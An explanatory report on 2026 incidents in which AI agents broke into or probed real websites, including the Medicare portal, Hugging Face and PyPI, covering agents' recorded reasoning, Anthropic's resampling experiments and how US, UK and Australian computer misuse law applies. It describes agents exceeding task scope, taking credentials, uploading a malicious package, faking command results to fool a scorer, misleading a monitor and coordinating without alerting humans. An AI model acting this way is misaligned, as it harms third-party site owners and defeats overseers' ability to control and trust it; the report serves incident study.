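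OpenAI's statement three days later removed most of the doubt. Guests on a statistics site may request reports, but OpenAI says its model ran commands on the server, looked through source code and took credentials. This account is hard to dismiss as a response to political pressure, because OpenAI had told Services Australia that the server was carrying out the model's instructions almost two weeks before the public heard anything. The agency's testers then helped confirm a vulnerability. The written files weren't all chart images either, since OpenAI described one as a test file that the model had made and read back.

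The archived code does suggest that the agent didn't have to defeat a login to reach the reporting interface, and OpenAI's email is consistent with that. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the agent "scaled the fence", but it seems more likely that the interface was open and that the agent forced its way into something further inside. This is a little uncertain, because the copy of the code that Alexander Martin links to dates from April 2025, more than a year before the access.

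The first results of the government's rapid review, released on November 10, included the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The review's executive summary doesn't explain how the agent got in. In it, PM&C writes that the incident matters "less in its immediate cyber impacts" than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness.

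Most newspapers and politicians had chosen their words long before. SBS News published *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) within hours of the announcement, and the prime minister's office wrote that a "rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated" government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the event the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Kwon told the inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that the agent had been used "in an accidental way". He was right that OpenAI had not intended the breach, but the agent's own steps are hard to call accidental because it used the access it had found to keep looking for its answer.

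### Hacking attempts in public records

On the day of Albanese's announcement, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026). Its evidence came from the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats, rather than from OpenAI or a victim. Agents had been using the service to fetch pages, and it had recorded their requests. The researchers collected about 30,000 scans, made between November 2025 and September 2026, that may have come from agents.

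Much of this traffic looked like agents gathering obscure data to answer search questions. On three occasions, after ordinary requests had failed, the agents tried standard methods of breaking into websites. They targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library on May 25 and 26, the public data site Data USA on May 28, and AIHW on June 20 and 21. The agents made only a few attempts each time, and the researchers saw no sign that any worked. Because the targets, tactics and timing match, the researchers link the Data USA and AIHW attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own.

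The AIHW dates don't quite fit the tabled documents, in which the agent gave up on AIHW before it entered the Medicare portal on June 19, so the traces may come from a second attempt or a different agent. OpenAI's and Transluce's accounts agree on the main point, that attempts to get past AIHW's access controls failed.

Cable and colleagues also found that the behavior escalated gradually. In November 2025, agents, possibly the same ones, were only requesting theme park statistics and Thai government data through different addresses. On March 6, 2026, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement figures requested them directly, then used a service that converts web pages into text, then built a more elaborate workaround. By May, agents were probing for security flaws. The researchers consider this consistent with agents learning the behavior over one or more training runs, but they don't claim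 to have proved it.

The researchers describe the three attempts as "malicious cyber activity", evidently because of the methods, although they argue that the agents were only trying to get data for mundane tasks. In the news coverage, the headline of Nolan (2026), *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, implies that the attempts succeeded, which the study did not find. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, is closer to the evidence.

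A week later, a second study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), added records from a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. On June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude and unsuccessful attempt to get around its normal filters. The data they wanted matched a question about which of four states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment. The question is in DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google that tests how well a model can find information online. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of these contained the combination of settings needed to answer the question.

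This match is good evidence that the agents were doing a search task. It also suggests a possible motive, since persisting can raise the score of a model graded on finding the answer. The tag is weaker evidence of who ran the agents, because anyone can add three letters to a web request. In a similar case at Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 requests about divorce records from 1905 to 1911 carried attack code. The researchers don't confidently attribute that activity to OpenAI.

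### What outside traces add

Records like these capture failed attempts, which victims may never notice. On September 25, Transluce told the Department of Education about the June attempt, and a spokesperson replied that the department had observed no impact on its services. The records also show activity as early as March, about two months before anything previously reported, and similar activity as late as September 16. Cable and colleagues published their data, so others can check the individual requests without relying on a company's summary.

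OpenAI may have already known about much of this. A spokesperson told Alexander Martin that many of the cases overlapped with ones in the company's own review, that it was prioritizing the most serious, and that the work would take months. That order makes sense for a company with many victims to notify, but it leaves until last the minor and failed attempts, which are useful for judging how common the behavior is.

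OpenAI's review also covers only OpenAI. In October, volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* reported that models from several other developers, including MiniMax M3, GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.5, had tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

But the traces have large gaps. They contain the agents' requests but not their instructions or reasoning, so researchers have to guess the task from the data the agents requested. An agent could also have broken in through a private scan or some other service and left nothing for Transluce to find. The three attempts in the first study don't include the one on the Medicare portal, so the search seems to have missed the most serious of these intrusions, which became public only because OpenAI reported it.

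### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in October

By the October 6 hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, meaning agents that took actions their users did not intend. According to Information Age, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models help search about 50 petabytes of records. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. One case can affect several organizations, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The 19 cases are those OpenAI had found, checked and chosen to publish by that date, not an estimate of how often such behavior occurs.

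At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for unauthorized activity on Australian government systems and found none. Three days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which covers cases involving real websites elsewhere, some run by US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

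In one of Anthropic's cases, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anyone can use a tip form, so the model probably needed no unauthorized access to send the tip. If "attack" means unauthorized access, the word covers the failed probe of a statistics site but not this tip, even though a false lead in a murder inquiry could do more damage.

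### Open data, refusals and flaws

In these cases, "hacking" has referred to three kinds of conduct: reading what a site's owner left open, working around a refusal, and exploiting a flaw.

OpenAI's September statement includes an example of the mildest kind. One of the company's models used the public crime map of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research and retrieved configuration details and operational logs as well as public data. The model apparently made its requests with credentials that the site gives to every visitor's browser.

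A case involving the Victorian Department of Health is less clear. Agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and configuration details from a reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible. The exposed key suggests that its owner was careless, but it gives little reason to think the owner consented to the agents' use of it.

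When an agent works around a refusal, it matters who refused. Some agents that fetched pages through outside services may have been avoiding limits that their own developer had placed on their internet access. That is serious for the developer, but it does little harm to the owner of a public statistics page. A registration page or bot check is different because the site's owner has set a condition for entry. Cable and colleagues found agents using aggressive tactics on many US government sites, sometimes against explicit usage policies, but found no case in these records of an agent reaching non-public information.

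Exploiting a flaw means making a system do something for a visitor that its owner never intended. Under the Election Assistance Commission's definition, even the failed attempts in these cases were attacks, although the agents were only looking for figures to answer research questions.

| Conduct | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what was open | New South Wales crime map | Configuration details, logs and site metadata |
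| Reading what was open, arguably | Victorian health reporting system, through an exposed key | Configuration details and aggregate survey statistics |
| Working around a refusal | Most of Anthropic's October cases | Minimal impact, according to Anthropic |
| Working around a refusal | Other developers' models at the Environmental Protection Agency | No success established |
| Trying to exploit a flaw | AIHW, Data USA, University of New Mexico, US Department of Education, Library and Archives Canada | No sign of success |
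| Exploiting a flaw | Medicare portal | Commands run, internal files and credentials taken, files written |

The Medicare portal incident may include all three. The agent probably entered through a public entrance and then made the server carry out its instructions, which is why "hack" is a fair word for the event as a whole. The refusals are the least certain part, because neither Albanese nor OpenAI explained in September what the blocks were. If the site returned a message saying that the agent lacked permission, the agent continued despite a clear warning, but if it returned only error messages, they may have indicated no more than badly formed requests.

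## What the models knew: recorded reasoning and experiments

The main evidence of whether the Medicare agent understood the portal's responses as a refusal is the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. Current models write such reasoning, called a chain of thought, between actions, and normally only the developer can read all of it. Much more of it is public for the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's incidents than for the Medicare case. Experiments that test how far to trust this reasoning are also public.

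An agent may not realize that it lacks permission because it doesn't recognize that a system is outside its task, that the system is real, or that the owner hasn't agreed to the agent's actions. In the Hugging Face intrusion, some agents wrote that the platform was outside their task and attacked it anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 mostly wrote that nothing it accessed was real.

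### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of these agents' reasoning. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

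Each agent was instructed to exploit its target through one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail the task. Some agents recognized that this didn't permit attacking Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope. It added that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and concluded, "We should continue." METR found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task.

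A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third found email credentials in a hacked sandbox and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the third agent obeyed. So the agents could recognize a limit and keep to it, but they seldom did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

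The veto also shows that some agents looked to other agents for permission. They had developed a system of holds and vetoes to avoid getting in each other's way, and one agent with newly acquired cloud credentials reasoned that no hold applied and that the board had not forbidden using the credentials outside Hugging Face. But the other agents had no authority over anyone's cloud account. Hardly any agents thought of asking or telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered raising an alarm, and none that did.

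People who hide what they are doing usually know that somebody would object, so signs of concealment might also show what the agents knew. At least 96 of the transcripts contain faked command results. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and both METR and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. The faking shows that agents knew the test prohibited their methods, but not that they knew Hugging Face had not agreed to them. Two other findings are more relevant to Hugging Face's consent. One agent submitted malicious code labeled as routine diagnostics to a private Hugging Face repository, and another looked for internet addresses that might get past the platform's filters by resembling home connections.

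This evidence shows that some agents knew they were out of bounds, but not how many of the 700 did. METR tested for this awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, sampled from 285 that OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases.

The transcripts were too long for the investigators to read themselves, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that these analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One analyst's write-up of the disguised code didn't make clear that the act was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had been too harsh, since the agent might have believed it had the repository owner's approval. If the analysts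 were biased this way, the report is more likely to understate what the agents knew than to exaggerate it.

### Restarting a recorded run

A transcript records only one run, so it can't show whether the model would have stopped if it had seen better evidence, or whether its stated reasons affected its actions. Anthropic investigated these questions by resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in a recorded run, often with edited evidence, to see whether it acts differently.

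The researchers cut the transcript just before an important action, give the model everything up to that point and let it continue. Model outputs are partly random, so the continuations differ, and the researchers can repeat the process many times to count how often the model takes the harmful step. Then they change one detail in the transcript, such as the name of the target, and count again. If the rate barely changes, that detail probably wasn't causing the behavior. In a related method, they insert a question from a human at the cut, such as whether the model's actions could affect real people, and record the answers.

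Resampling doesn't depend on the model describing its own motives accurately, but the situation is artificial. In longer continuations, another Claude model makes up the outside systems' responses. The restarted model also reads a record in which it has already misbehaved, and may simply carry on the same way. Anthropic used AI graders to classify most of the results and trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

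Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor, which is a reason for caution about such graders. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the PyPI incident when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

### Mythos 5 and the real internet

Early in the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 came across the bot protection on PyPI's registration page and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it reasoned that uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not okay. It then decided, with fair confidence, that the internet was simulated, and went on. The model had stated the relevant rule correctly but was wrong about whether the internet was real.

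Anthropic tested whether the model could tell if output came from a real system. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run without the context and asked whether it was real. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be probably real. During the run, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions it attributed the evidence to the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address whether the evidence was real.

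The gap is striking, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The separate copies were answering a direct question that nobody asked the model during its run. The model had also read a prompt, which the copies had not, saying that there was no internet access. A person told this would reasonably discount the first few signs to the contrary, but that excuse gets weaker as the signs accumulate over a long run.

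The model's answers to inserted questions changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. Much later, it jumped back to about 40%, just after the software replaced the long record with a summary to save space. The model could still recognize the risk, but the accumulated text seems to have interfered. The timing also matters because the model was most ready to admit the danger at about the time it chose the plan.

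Mythos 5 answered other questions inconsistently. It admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it conceded some chance of harm, such as 10%, and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it said in 56% of cases that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in 7%. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed.

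In the resampling experiments, the researchers added evidence that the system was real, such as genuine certificate details, just before the model committed to the plan. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Evidence that the system was fake made no clear difference to that share either. In one continuation, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

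Another experiment suggests that Mythos 5 did take into account whether its target was real. When the researchers added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of these continuations, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model seems to have treated the target being real as a reason to stop only when this was certain, not when it was highly probable.

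A reminder of the rules also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity had followed, and 40% when three turns had followed. With no reminder, it never stopped. The model could still read the message three turns later, so the presence of a rule in its context is weak evidence that it is applying the rule.

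Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, but for 44 of those the tool produced text indicating that the surroundings were real. This hints that the model had doubts it didn't write down. However, the tool can make things up, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own. The company has published the whole transcript, so outsiders can at least check its reading of the model's words.

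### Two models that looked for a way out

The unnamed research model had the best record of the three that Anthropic studied in depth, because it recognized that a company was real and stopped. But when the researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated. So its decision to stop depended partly on evidence that the company was real and partly on chance.

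The same model gave up the whole task when it was given a way to. In one experiment, the researchers changed its instructions to offer a command that would end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used the command every time, within four turns of discovering that its assigned target was down.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had such an abort command, but a configuration error stopped it from working. The model tried to abort after accidentally cutting off its own target, then tried seven more times during the run. It raised the possibility that the systems it was entering belonged to unrelated parties in only 1% of its recorded reasoning. When asked later what gave it the right to enter them, it always answered that the exercise did.

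### Opus 4.7 and permission

The similar-name incident comes closest to a direct test of whether a model understood permission, because Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real. Anthropic inserted questions throughout the attack. The model identified the company as a real operating business in 89% of its answers, and answered that it was authorized to access the system in 75%. When asked what the system was, it rated a real company that had made an arrangement with the organizers as the most likely explanation.

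The model's instructions mentioned no such arrangement. The model inferred it from the shared name and from its ability to reach the site from the exercise network. When the researchers replayed key moments of the run, the model's reasoning mentioned ownership or authorization only 1.5% of the time.

The assumption did affect what the model did. The researchers restarted the run with various additions and measured how often the model went on interacting with the company's site:

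| Added to the record | Any interaction with the site | Altering data, scanning or trying to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior hardly changed when it was given more evidence that the company was real, as one would expect if it already knew this, but changed a great deal when it was given evidence that permission was missing. This is good evidence that it went ahead because it believed the attack was authorized, and better evidence than its own statements could provide.

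But the assumption was weak. When the researchers asked who exactly had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. In one exchange it added that it should have stopped as soon as it realized where it was. Anthropic describes this as the model acknowledging that it had overstepped. The question was leading, however, and the company warns elsewhere in the same assessment that the phrasing of questions influenced the answers. At the least, Opus 4.7 could work out that it had no permission when asked about it.

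### Replications with other models

Anthropic compared models by restarting one model's run with a later model, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1, in charge. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5 itself. In the research model's run, however, Opus 5 almost always went on to attack the neighboring systems.

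To see how models behave from the start of a task, the company built simulated scenarios based on the summer's incidents. An automated auditor constructed the environments. In the capture-the-flag scenario, models could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, the researchers counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In a second scenario, models had ordinary technical work that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. A third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

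| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag scenario | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the capture-the-flag scenario, which suggests that the PyPI incident was not a fluke. However, the older Sonnet 4.6 left the sandbox at a higher rate than Mythos 5 did. The only model that attacked the simulated Hugging Face was a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating. It did so in 38% of its runs.

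These rates are weak evidence of how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use, because the auditor tries to provoke it. They are even weaker evidence of what the models knew. Whenever a model did severe harm in the capture-the-flag scenario, its reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. Nobody real was involved in these scenarios, so a researcher can't easily tell a model that correctly recognized the test from one that would use the same excuse anywhere.

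In a different kind of replication, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. That result is preliminary, but it fits Anthropic's finding that explicit limits affect behavior.

### Belief, recklessness and intent

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A practical test is whether changing the supposed belief also changes the behavior. Opus 4.7's assumption that it had permission passes this test. Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation mostly fail it, since the model attacked at the same rate even when it was led to say that the target might be real. An honest mistake therefore doesn't fully explain the PyPI incident. But this doesn't prove that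 the model secretly knew the target was real, because it did stop when the evidence was beyond doubt.

Mythos 5 may have continued out of habit, with a ready reason for doing so, rather than from any settled view on the matter. That habit could plausibly have come from its training. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior by saying that a website or program was only simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic suspects that models lean toward that conclusion when unsure because so many training environments are simulations. But the excuse became less common as training went on, so the company doesn't think that training was clearly rewarding it.

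OpenAI found that in one of the training runs behind its main research model, probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure became more common and was sometimes rewarded. A model trained this way could break into a system without first considering whether it was allowed to.

The experiments support Anthropic's charge of recklessness against Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 quite well, as the company uses the word. In law, recklessness usually also requires awareness of the risk, and the evidence for that is weaker. The 88% figure comes from continuations in which a researcher had raised the subject, so it shows that the model could recognize the danger when asked, but not that it was considering the danger during the original run. The passage about the real PyPI is better evidence because it comes from that run and was unprompted.

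Written reasoning can leave out or misstate what drives a model, but some statements in it are more credible than others. One agent wrote that its user had not authorized access to Hugging Face, which was a reason not to continue with the task. That is harder to explain as an excuse than Mythos 5's statement that its surroundings were simulated, which removed an obstacle to finishing its task. The statement about authorization therefore deserves more weight as evidence of what the agent had understood.

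The Hugging Face agents plainly meant to get in. To learn why, METR's analysts sorted the motives expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted task solutions or the records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, which differs a little from the early account of agents stealing answers. The analysts had no time to check the sorting carefully, but none of the motives they listed was to harm the company.

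## Computer misuse statutes and the judgments that interpret them

Most computer misuse offenses don't require a wish to harm anyone. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant did a certain act, without authorization and with a certain state of mind, and only some offenses also require harm. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* and Part 10.7 of Australia's Criminal Code combine these elements differently, so the same conduct could be a complete offense in one country and only an attempt in another. All three countries have joined the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, which requires members to criminalize certain conduct but gives them some choice about the details.

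### The act: getting in, or trying to

The basic CFAA offense is to access a computer intentionally, without authorization or beyond it, and obtain information as a result. The information doesn't have to be secret or valuable. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, an appeals court opinion about a shopping agent, recounts how the law expanded. In 1984 it covered only computers that held national security or financial data or that the government used. Since 1996 it has covered any "protected computer", which includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. That definition covers nearly every computer on the internet, including many outside the United States.

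Section 1 of the UK Act applies at an earlier stage. A person commits the offense if he "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. He doesn't have to succeed, so someone who tries a guessed password on a stranger's account has done the act even if the password is wrong. The failed attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and the other statistics sites would fully meet the act element if UK law applied to them. In the United States and Australia, they could only be attempted offenses, which are also crimes there.

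Under section 1, the intent also doesn't have to be directed at any particular program, data or computer. This fits the PyPI incident, because Claude Mythos 5 didn't know who would install its package.

Australia created its current computer offenses through the *Cybercrime Act 2001*, which added Part 10.7 to the Criminal Code. Under Part 10.7, access to data means displaying or otherwise outputting it, copying or moving it, or, for a program, running it. A person "causes" unauthorized access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. This definition could matter a great deal for AI agents, because a company can substantially contribute to an intrusion by building the agent, starting it and paying for the computers it runs on, even if no employee typed a command.

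### Permission for what?

The UK Act has the clearest definition of unauthorized access. Under section 17, a person's access is unauthorized if they aren't entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and don't have consent to it from anyone who is. Consent therefore applies only to particular kinds of access. Permission to order a chart from a public statistics site, for example, doesn't include permission to read the site's program files. The section also covers a person who causes an unauthorized act without doing it personally.

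Under Australia's Criminal Code, access is unauthorized if the person isn't entitled to cause it. But the basic access offense, section 478.1, protects only restricted data, which the Code defines as data held in a computer to which access is "restricted by an access control system associated with a function of the computer". A prosecutor must therefore prove both that the accused had no permission and that a technical control restricted access to the data. If an agency accidentally puts a confidential file on an open web page, a stranger who reads it probably doesn't commit this offense, even if the stranger can tell that the agency would object.

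The Budapest Convention's access offense covers access "without right". Its official explanatory report states that a person who enters a system that is free and open to the public does so with right. Members may limit the offense to people who infringe security measures. Australia's restricted data rule is close to that option, while the UK's broader offense has no such condition.

The CFAA doesn't define "without authorization". It defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that one isn't entitled to obtain or alter, but that mostly shifts the difficulty to the word "entitled". American courts have had to decide what both "without authorization" and "entitled" mean.

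### State of mind and harm

The access offenses in Britain and Australia require the accused to know that the access is unauthorized, so a person who carelessly assumes they have permission doesn't commit them. The CFAA requires the access to be intentional but doesn't separately mention knowledge.

The CFAA also has three grades of damage offense, set out in the official text on govinfo (2014), the US government's publishing site. The most serious is knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or a command and thereby intentionally causing damage. It doesn't require the offender to access the victim's computer, so it can cover malware that victims download themselves. The next is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage. The least serious is the same unauthorized access when it causes both damage and loss, with no mental element required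 for the harm.

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying a secret file leaves the original intact, so on the plain wording it isn't damage, however valuable the secret. Loss is broader and includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense. A victim who has lost at least $5,000 in a year can sue, even if the intruder altered nothing.

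Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers unauthorized acts done with intent to impair a computer's operation, or with recklessness about impairing it, even if no impairment follows. The nearest Australian offense, section 477.2, is similar. It requires that the accused modify data, know that the modification is unauthorized and be reckless about whether it will impair the data or access to it.

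| Offense | Must harm result? | Is recklessness enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US: access that obtains information | No, though a private lawsuit requires $5,000 of loss | No |
| US: transmission that intentionally causes damage | Yes, damage | No |
| US: access that recklessly causes damage | Yes, damage | Yes, about the damage |
| US: access that causes damage and loss | Yes, both | The harm needs no mental element |
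| UK section 1: unauthorized access | No | No |
| UK section 3: unauthorized acts that may impair | No | Yes, about the impairment |
| Australia section 478.1: restricted data | No | No |
| Australia section 477.2: modification that may impair | No | Yes, about the impairment |
| Budapest Convention: illegal access | No | No |

Where recklessness is enough for one of these offenses, it must be recklessness about the harm. A person who is reckless about whether they will enter somebody else's system doesn't commit any of these offenses on that ground alone.

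Australia has a more serious offense in section 477.1, but it fits the 2026 cases badly. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 477.1 Criminal Code Act 1995* explains that the prosecution must prove the accused knew the access was unauthorized and intended to commit or facilitate a further serious offense through that access. If an agent sought only spending figures or test answers, a prosecutor would have little evidence of that intent.

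### Morris: intended access, unintended damage

Schneier had the case of Robert Morris in mind when he asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI. In November 1988, Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a self-copying program, onto the early internet. He wanted to show that network security was inadequate, so he designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. It was supposed to check whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. Morris worried that administrators would defeat it by faking a "yes", so he had it install another copy one time in seven even when the answer was yes. He badly underestimated how often the worm would run this check. It multiplied until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers crashed or stopped responding. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to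 kill the worm, but by then the network was too clogged for the message to help much.

A jury convicted Morris under an early version of the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The judges read "intentionally" as applying only to the access, partly because Congress had removed a second reference to intent when it revised the law in 1986.

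Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorization, since he had legitimate accounts on several of the university computers on the network. The court rejected this argument because he had found holes in the programs for sending mail and looking up other users that gave him a "special and unauthorized access route" into other machines, and had not used the programs for anything related to their intended function. The worm also guessed passwords and reached computers on which he had no account. A person who exploits a flaw in a program can therefore be entering without authorization, even if the program is open to everyone for another purpose.

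Congress has since rewritten the damage provisions, but the lowest grade of offense still works roughly as the court described. If someone intentionally breaks into a computer and causes damage and loss, not expecting the damage is no defense.

This makes *Morris* a good precedent for cases where the harm was unexpected, but a poor one for cases where the access itself was unexpected. Morris built a program to get into other people's computers, and it did. OpenAI and Anthropic told their models to break into practice targets, and the models went on to access other people's systems. A prosecutor who relied on *Morris* would still have to prove that someone intended that access, which is much harder when no human chose the target.

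### Open gates, closed gates and revoked permission

The Supreme Court considered the meaning of authorization in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The government argued that he had exceeded his authorized access because his purpose was improper.

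The court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. It adopted a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, under which a person either can or can't enter a computer system, and either can or can't enter particular areas inside it. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so searching it for a bad reason wasn't a CFAA offense. Someone with access to one part of a system exceeds their authorization if they get into files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

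However, the court declined in a footnote to decide whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password, or whether a contract or policy can close one too. This omission is important for AI agents because they constantly meet both kinds of limit. For example, a website may give its data to any visitor's browser while its terms of use prohibit automated visitors.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had already partly answered that question in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered users' contacts from several social networks. Users gave Power access to their Facebook accounts, and it used this access to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power changed addresses and carried on.

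The court held that breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA. It also found that Power could at first have reasonably thought its users' consent was sufficient, but not after it received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. The court compared Power to a person who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw the visitor out even though the friend gave permission.

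The same court later limited the power of such letters in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). The company hiQ had been collecting data from public LinkedIn profiles despite a letter telling it to stop. The court thought the CFAA's ban on access without authorization probably didn't apply to pages that anyone could read without logging in, because reading them requires no permission. An owner can therefore still withdraw permission to use a password-protected system by letter, but probably can't use the CFAA to exclude one reader from an open web page.

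### Amazon v. Perplexity: the March injunction

In November 2025, Amazon relied on *Power Ventures* when it sued Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it browses the store and shops from the customer's account.

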